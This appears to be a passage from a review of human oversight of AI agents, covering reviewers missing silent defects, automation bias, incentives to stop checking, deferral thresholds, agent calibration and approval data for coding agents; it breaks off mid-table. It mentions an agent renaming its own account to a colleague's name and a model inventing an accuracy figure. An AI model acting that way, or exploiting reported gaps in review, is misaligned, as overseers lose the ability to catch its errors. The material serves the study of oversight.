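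Differences in the baseline, the relative skill of human and AI, and private information together explain most of the disagreement between these studies. But no experiment here varied these factors one at a time, and the team experiments with the largest gains over an agent alone used models from 2024. A current agent would fail on fewer of the same web tasks, so a person would have less to repair, but a traveller's unstated preferences would be just as hard for the agent to guess.

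## Can people tell when a plausible result is wrong?

A silent defect is an error that leaves no visible sign such as an error message or a failed test. For example, an agent might book a flight for the wrong date. Better models and automatic checks remove many visible errors, so silent ones may make up a growing share of the errors human reviewers have to find.

### Supervising a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In each task, the agent wrote one function, and the participant had to get it to pass automatic checks before submitting it. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

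The researchers controlled the agent's errors across six tasks. Its code was correct on two. On two others it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two it passed the checks but contained a silent defect. In one of these, the code was meant to total each member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

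Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The table shows how far they got with each one:

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
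| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

People rarely skipped checking altogether, but when they missed a defect, they usually had not yet seen any evidence that something was wrong. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which left the agent to decide what could be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. In this experiment, people could find every defect from the output alone if they thought of the right tests.

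Participants had little idea when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they resolved than for those they missed (4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the session, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so it was almost useless for identifying misses. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a bit more informative, since they tended to be higher on the tasks where participants caught the defect.

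Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped those who missed it. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

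More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents a lot does not seem to teach people how to check them.

This creates a problem if agents do the work people would have learned from. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. In Naito's summary of the argument (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026), people are left to monitor a system that usually works and to intervene when it fails in unfamiliar ways. Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not an experiment, and a single-session study can't show whether skills decline. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues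 held before their main experiment, one AI user said their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

The 39% is not a general estimate of how many silent defects people catch, because resolution rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different average. The tasks also had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. The paper gives no damage rate for the correct code, so its results can't be used directly in the break-even formula.

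### Experts who receive wrong advice

People show automation bias when they adopt an automated recommendation without checking it themselves. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to how people allocate limited attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

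Trials with language models have found the same kind of effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the misled physicians did worse than they would have unaided.

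In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The paper's counts also imply that the LLM alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions. The physicians did better with the LLM than without it, but worse than the LLM alone. With its help, they were right in 31 of the 92 decisions it got wrong (34%). They were wrong in 67 of the 644 it got right (10%), mostly because they kept a wrong answer of their own. At those rates, physician review would improve on the LLM's accuracy only if the LLM were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

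Physicians were much less likely to repair an error that looked well supported. They judged whether each source supported the LLM's answer, and they repaired 23 of 46 errors (50%) when they thought none did, but only 8 of 46 (17%) when they thought at least one did. Among physicians whose own first answer had been right, 23 of 25 kept it when they saw no support for the LLM's answer, compared with 8 of 23 when they saw some.

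Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, and a physician who already leaned towards the LLM's answer may have read its sources more generously. It was also reasonable to trust an answer with good sources. On questions that three physicians had rated, the LLM was right 93% of the time when at least one source supported its answer and 66% of the time when none did. Sources that seemed to support the answer helped physicians overall, but when the answer was wrong, they made the error much harder to catch.

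The format of the advice also seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses in different formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis and 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning. They gave it 63% to 80% of the time if it came first in a list of five diagnoses. Format doesn't explain all of this difference, because GPT-4 was wrong on somewhat different cases in each format and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes alone.

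### When errors are rare

The physicians in the Pakistani trial who received flawed advice faced an error in half their cases, and the coding agent produced faulty code on four of six tasks. An agent worth using would usually be right far more often, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear.

Much of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

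*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts in threshold, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

A higher miss rate is therefore not necessarily a sign of carelessness, since an ideal reviewer would also flag less when errors are rare. False alarms usually fall too. Inattention may also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often people's minds wandered while they searched for common or rare targets, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

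The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding targets unequally improved detection of the rare ones, but how often a target appeared still had a stronger influence than its reward.

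People who review agents' work may be less affected than the participants in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such feedback, because a silent defect may be discovered weeks later or never. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and gradually assign more cases to the rare category. A reviewer who did this would fix more errors but also spoil more correct work. Participants in these studies did not review plans or code, so it is unclear which pattern would apply to people who do.

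### When checking stops paying

Reviewers may also check less because they gain less from checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it costs to motivate someone to check it.

Suppose that careful checking costs a reviewer effort worth $c$ per result and repairs a share $r$ of errors, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the agent's error rate is $e$, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by $e\,r$. The reviewer therefore gains from checking only if

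$$\text{bonus} > \frac{c}{e\,r}$$

If checking costs $1 and repairs 80% of errors, the bonus for a correct result must exceed $12.50 to make checking worthwhile when the agent errs 10% of the time, $125 when it errs 1% of the time, and $1,250 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The employer would pay almost all of these bonuses for results that were correct before anyone checked them.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem. Under simple rules like this one, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to $1/e$. Under more elaborate rules it may grow more slowly, but still without limit. Random spot checks don't help, because a reviewer who approves everything from a good agent will nearly always pass the checks.

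In the model, reviewers care only about pay and effort, not professional pride or fear of blame. People who stop checking also aren't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a wrong ticket would cost a traveller $500, and checking again costs $1 and fixes 80% of errors. Checking then costs more than it saves once the agent gets fewer than one booking in 400 wrong.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affects effort among 181 professional recruiters, who judged applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. Some had no AI, while others received recommendations that they knew to be about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI's recommendations less often than those with the 85% AI.

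They were also more accurate than the recruiters with the better AI, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that accounted for their confidence, not in the share of correct decisions. Most of the difference came from experienced recruiters, and the group with perfect recommendations did best. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when the AI is better, but weaker evidence that their final decisions get worse.

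For a more accurate AI to lead to worse final decisions, reviewers would have to repair a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 25% of the time, and reviewers repair 60% of its errors and never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Then 10% of the final decisions are wrong. If the AI is instead wrong 15% of the time, the final decisions are worse only if reviewers repair less than a third of its errors.

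Yin and colleagues propose planting errors whose correct answers the employer already knows, and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of results contain a planted error, a bonus slightly above $25 makes the same $1 check worthwhile for the reviewer, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. The expected cost is about $1 per result. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers could learn to look only for the planted ones. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

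### A repair rate that changes with the agent

The dermatology physicians repaired far fewer of the LLM's errors when its sources seemed to support those errors. The break-even formula doesn't account for this, because it uses a fixed repair rate for each reviewer. If a better agent makes fewer but more plausible errors, the repair rate may fall along with the error rate.

This can happen even if reviewers work exactly as before. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 75% of the defects involving refunds, but only 8% of those in which the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. If an agent made both errors equally often, reviewers would resolve about 42% of them. If its developers then eliminated the refund error, that rate would fall to 8%, and the reviewers would seem to have become much worse even though the agent had improved.

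Reviewers may also have less time for each result as agents produce more work. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions reduce the hours examiners have for each application. After a promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

He and colleagues' argument depends on people being able to fix an agent's errors, and a measurement made with one agent doesn't establish this for its successor. A reviewer who repaired 40% of errors when the agent failed on 30% of tasks might repair only 10% when it fails on 2%. If the reviewer spoiled no correct results, the share still wrong after review would fall from 18% to 1.8%. But the reviewer would be correcting only 2 results in 1,000, and spoiling about 0.2% of the correct ones would cancel that benefit.

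The strongest evidence against a steady decline is that participants improved during the coding experiment. They did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did not make extra checks more often in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant who had failed a task in the first round suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second.

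The repair rate can rise quickly when people learn that they have been missing errors, though practice with the tasks may also have contributed. But the agent was wrong just as often in the second round, and participants now had reason to expect it. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still look for errors after a long run of correct results.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. The researchers consider this suggestive evidence that a visible failure makes people more careful only for a short time.

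Even that interpretation may go too far. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the effect of a failure wore off, detection should have returned to about that level, not dropped to 9%, unless a success straight after a failure is especially reassuring. The paper also reports that participants resolved 40% of all the silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 out of 35, but the two groups add up to only 13 resolved defects. The groups are small enough that one case could noticeably change their rates.

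Warnings can also improve review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the gain may come from this automatic check rather than from physicians being more careful.

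## When should a person step in?

Reviewers seem to miss more errors when errors are rare and plausible, and checking takes about as much attention whether or not an action contains an error. People may therefore do better to check some actions closely and leave the rest to the agent. They can't use the break-even formula to choose which actions to check, because it counts a lost payment and a badly set alarm as one error each.

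### Stakes and attention

Suppose an action is wrong with probability $p$. If nobody corrects it, the error costs $L$. Spoiling a correct action costs $D$, and looking at the action at all costs $c$ in time and attention. With a repair rate of $r$ and a damage rate of $h$, review is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,L \;>\; (1-p)\,h\,D + c$$

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average, and the right side is the damage it does plus the attention it takes. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm and the attention term is zero, this reduces to the break-even formula.

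Take two actions that the agent gets wrong 5% of the time, an irreversible payment of 1,000 euros and an alarm setting. The reviewer repairs 40% of errors and damages 5% of correct actions, as in the earlier examples, and the costs are invented:

| | Payment | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if an error stands | €1,000 | €10 |
| Cost of spoiling a correct action | €20 (a late fee) | €10 |
| Attention | €1 | €0.25 |
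| Expected loss prevented | €20.00 | €0.20 |
| Expected damage | €0.95 | €0.48 |
| Net gain from review | €18.05 | −€0.53 |
| Review is worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeds | 0.5% | 17% |

Even a reviewer who never spoiled a correct alarm would lose five cents on each one.

Much of the difference comes from the payment being irreversible. If the bank could reverse the payment within a day, and the user would notice nine out of ten mistakes in that time, the average loss from an error would fall to €100. Review would then save an average of €2.00 and cost €1.95, making it barely worthwhile.

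The idea behind this rule predates LLMs. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that when a user's goal is uncertain, software should compare the expected utility of acting, asking the user and doing nothing. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies a simple version to LLM agents: the agent should hand over a decision when its probability of being right is below $1 - c/L$. This rule assumes that the person is always correct. Under it, the agent should ask about the alarm unless it is at least 97.5% sure. With the fallible reviewer above, it should ask only if it is less than 83% sure, so assuming a perfect reviewer makes the agent ask too often.

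Both versions of the rule depend on the probability that this particular action is wrong, not the agent's average error rate. An agent that gets 5% of payments wrong might rarely make mistakes on the monthly rent but often make them on first payments to new suppliers.

### Before, during or after

A person can get involved at several points, each of which suits different errors:

| Moment | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
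|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Actions nobody wants, such as deleting a database | Someone has to foresee them |
| Joint planning | A misread request or a missing step | The agent hasn't made its execution errors yet |
| Approval before an action | Irreversible harm | Most requests are for safe actions |
| Live monitoring | Loops and drifting off the task | It takes constant attention |
| Review afterwards | Use of a wrong result | Too late for anything the agent has already done |
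| A question from the agent | Errors from missing information | The agent has to notice that it is unsure |

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the timing of human involvement would have mattered. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Approving the plan beforehand would not have helped, because the plan to ask Alex was fine. A person asked to approve the renaming would probably have noticed the problem, and anyone watching the run would have noticed the waiting. A review at the end would have come after the agent had changed the account and wasted the whole run.

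In their 95 failed runs, a person approving the initial plan could have caught at most 39% of the faults. In 37 runs, the fault began while the agents were setting up the task or choosing what to do. In the other 58, it began while they were carrying out an action, reading a result or doing later work. Approval would probably have caught fewer than 37, because agents also make choices throughout a run.

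In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers.

Before starting a task, some of these developers listed things the agent must never delete and kept a file of standing instructions for each project. Others used the default settings. Many also planned with the agent, splitting the work into small parts that they could test separately. One sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code and left the rest to the agent. The developers prepared in these ways partly to have less to review and repair later, but they found it hard to know how much detail an agent needed.

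The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning as it ran, though some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks finish too quickly to be worth watching. When an agent went off course, some developers found that correcting it didn't work and that they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They reviewed more closely when the stakes were higher, much as the rule recommends. One developer read and approved every line of code for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, they also had to review everything again, since it might have changed something else.

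To save time, some developers treated a good plan as evidence of what the agent had done, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts are risky, because a third of the perfect plans in He and colleagues' experiment still led to failure, and tests don't reveal silent defects.

The participants were experienced, enthusiastic users describing their own habits, so the study can't show how common each habit is or how many errors it catches.

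### How an agent can decide to ask

If the agent decides when to involve a person, the simplest method is a confidence threshold. The agent acts if its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise defers to the person. The rule above gives the right threshold if the agent's confidence is calibrated.

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how likely the person is to be right. If the agent has a 60% chance of being right and the person only 50%, deferring to the person makes a correct answer less likely. Partly for this reason, Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing by routing questions according to confidence.

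In learning to defer, a system learns how to answer and, at the same time, when to pass a case to an expert (*Knowing When to Ask for Help*, 2026). It needs past cases that show how well the expert does, and these become outdated when the expert or the agent changes. The expert can also be another model. In the paper's own method, a weaker model hands over to a stronger one, and can do so partway through an answer.

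Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold so as to guarantee a chosen success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, an early system that lets a robot ask for help with its plans. For a target of 85%, it works roughly like this:

1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and label the right next action in each.
2. For each situation, a language model writes four possible actions. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five options a probability.
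3. The program ranks the 400 probabilities that the model gave to the right actions and takes the 341st highest as the cut-off.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose the cut-off is 20% and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 50% and the metal one 35%, the robot asks which to use. If it gives them 92% and 5%, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

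The guarantee is that the set of remaining options $C$ contains the right action $y$ with at least the chosen probability:

$$P(y \in C) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted failure rate, 15% in this example. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, the probability the model gives its right action is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of reaching the cut-off is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. An unlucky set of examples could still produce a bad cut-off, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter one that keeps the guarantee valid for 99% of possible sets. For plans with several steps, they rank whole sequences by the lowest probability in each.

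The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. Worse probabilities only make the robot ask for help more often. On one set of kitchen tasks with the same target, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples, the person chooses the right option whenever it is available, and the robot identifies objects correctly and carries out the chosen action. Even then, the guarantee is an average over all situations, including those in which the robot asks for help. If the robot asks in 67% of cases and fails in 15%, all of the failures could be among the 33% it handles alone, so it would get 45% of those wrong.

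A guaranteed success rate can also require a lot of help. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it completed 74% of the trials but asked for help at least once in 92% of them. Without help, it completed 38%.

More recent methods take a similar approach. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), several models debate an answer. The system acts only if similar past cases show that the answer is reliable enough, and otherwise sends the case to a person.

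### Do agents know when they are likely to fail?

Two properties of an agent's confidence matter here: calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is whether the agent's confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

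Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested both on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model as the coding agent estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code:

| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
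| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures at least as well as those made afterwards, although 100 tasks are too few to establish a difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the judging agent's confidence. Estimates made during the work were little help, because confidence usually fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs.

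Overconfidence alone is easy to correct. If an agent estimates a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, its operator can scale the estimates down. Asking the judging agent to look for bugs had a similar effect for GPT, lowering its estimates by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures. Poor discrimination, where the estimates don't separate successes from failures, is harder to fix because rescaling doesn't change which tasks have the highest confidence. An operator who used Gemini's estimates to choose which work to review would be choosing almost at random. But the judging agents couldn't run tests, so these results may understate what an agent can learn about its own work.

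In research tasks, an agent's stated confidence predicts success better at the last step than earlier. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models state their confidence after every step while answering hard questions, mostly by searching the web. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

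A likely reason is that the agents kept changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search does little to predict the outcome if the agent is about to drop it. Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. This suits research, where a failed run wastes only time and computing, but not an agent that makes payments along the way.

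Training can improve early estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its chance of eventual success at every step of text-based household tasks. Part of its reward was

$$1-(\text{confidence}-\text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Honest estimates earn the most on average. If the real chance of success is 30%, an agent that says 30% earns 0.79 on average, and one that says 90% earns 0.43. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and actual success from 0.42 to less than 0.12, without making the agent less successful.

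The trained agent could identify at the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such an agent would be more useful for deciding which tasks to give to a person than for deciding when a person should interrupt.

An agent has to act on its chance of failure as well as know it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, along with a prediction rule and its accuracy. They estimated the accuracy at which each model was as likely to act as to defer. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models deferred more often than not even at the highest accuracies. Nobody had told the models what errors or reviews cost, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a company that switched models could unknowingly change how often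 its agent asked for help.

GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and deferring 65% of the time, and 87% of the time when researchers told it that the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a review and let it reason for longer. A small model trained on worked examples of the calculation that weighs these penalties got nearly every choice right. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, however, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Models can learn to apply the calculation, but they still need a good estimate of their chance of being right.

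Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a separate sample of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Asking more on harder tasks is sensible, but these counts don't show which questions were necessary or how often the agent should have asked and didn't. Questions about vague requests could be valuable, since rewriting ambiguous instructions removed about a quarter of GPT-5's failures on desktop tasks.

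### How much review does a reliability target take?

If an agent handles a share $k$ of cases alone and gets a share $a$ of them right, and reviewers get a share $b$ of the others right, the share of all cases that end up right is

$$R = k\,a + (1-k)\,b$$

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this formula to compare 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system reported its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. They assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases right, rather than having any clinicians review them.

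For a target of 76%, 14 of the 16 systems needed a person to review between 21% and 68% of cases. Here are some of them:

| System | Right on its own | Cases sent to a person | Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 42% | 89% |
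| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 68% | 79% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Of the two systems outside the range, one missed the target. The other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a person.

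For a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. This result depends heavily on how Chatrath and colleagues set the thresholds. To allow for chance, they aimed five points above the target, at 90%. They also assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate, so a system could reach 90% only by sending them almost every case. At the lower target, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was already 85.6% with review of 30% of cases.

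The assumption that reviewers get 90% of cases right matters more than the target. Reviewers would be given the cases in which the system was least confident, and these may be hard for people too. If reviewers got only 85% of them right, GPT-5.6 Luna would no longer meet even the 76% target.

### Approvals, interruptions and automatic mode

As users of coding agents gain experience, they require step-by-step approval less often but interrupt the agent more. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones.

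Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't need approval for each action also gets further before its user objects. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their agents closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users at the start.

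Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans they see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. People seem to think harder about plans than about single commands, though they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. However, participants in He and colleagues' study made plans slightly worse on average.

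Approval rates can't show how many errors people miss. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous and a user rejects 30. The approval rate is 97% whether the rejected requests include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them. Interruption counts have the same limitation because they reflect only the problems that someone noticed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when companies report how much code passes through human review, the figure doesn't show how closely anyone read the code, how many defects got through or whether the review changed any decision.

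Measuring how often people miss errors requires errors that someone already knows about. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its automatic alternative works better.

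Still, with such a low rate, routine approval takes a lot of work. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would have to answer about 7,350 requests for each one they stopped. At five seconds per request, that is about ten hours of work, which would be worthwhile only if a dangerous command did more damage than those hours of labor cost.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default with a program that blocks risky actions and allows the rest. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with this program than under the previous default. The program blocked 937 (89.0%) of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised that share to 89.6%. Anthropic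 still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

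## What should a reviewer be shown and asked to do?

A program that blocks dangerous commands can't check whether the agent has done the task properly. Someone has to review the work, and what they are shown affects which errors they can find. Most agents produce a log of everything they did. The log usually contains the evidence of an error, but reading it can take longer than doing the task.

### The full log

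*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used *Magentic-UI*, the system that waits for the user to accept a plan. It operates a web browser and logs its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent run three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online cart, save a website's tuna appetizer recipes to a file, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium passes in 10 of 12.

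In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

Nine of the 12 participants found the log and plans too long or repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final result. Some opened the log only if the result seemed wrong, so a plausible estimate of a ticket price would give them no reason to open it. The study tested only one interface, so it doesn't prove that a shorter log would have helped.

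### Three summaries

In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The researchers summarized each run by hand in one of three formats: a flowchart of the main actions, a short text that explained the answer and linked to screenshots, or a checklist of what a correct answer must satisfy. The checklist came with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family did not live in Washington State. Participants could always see the full log as well.

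| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
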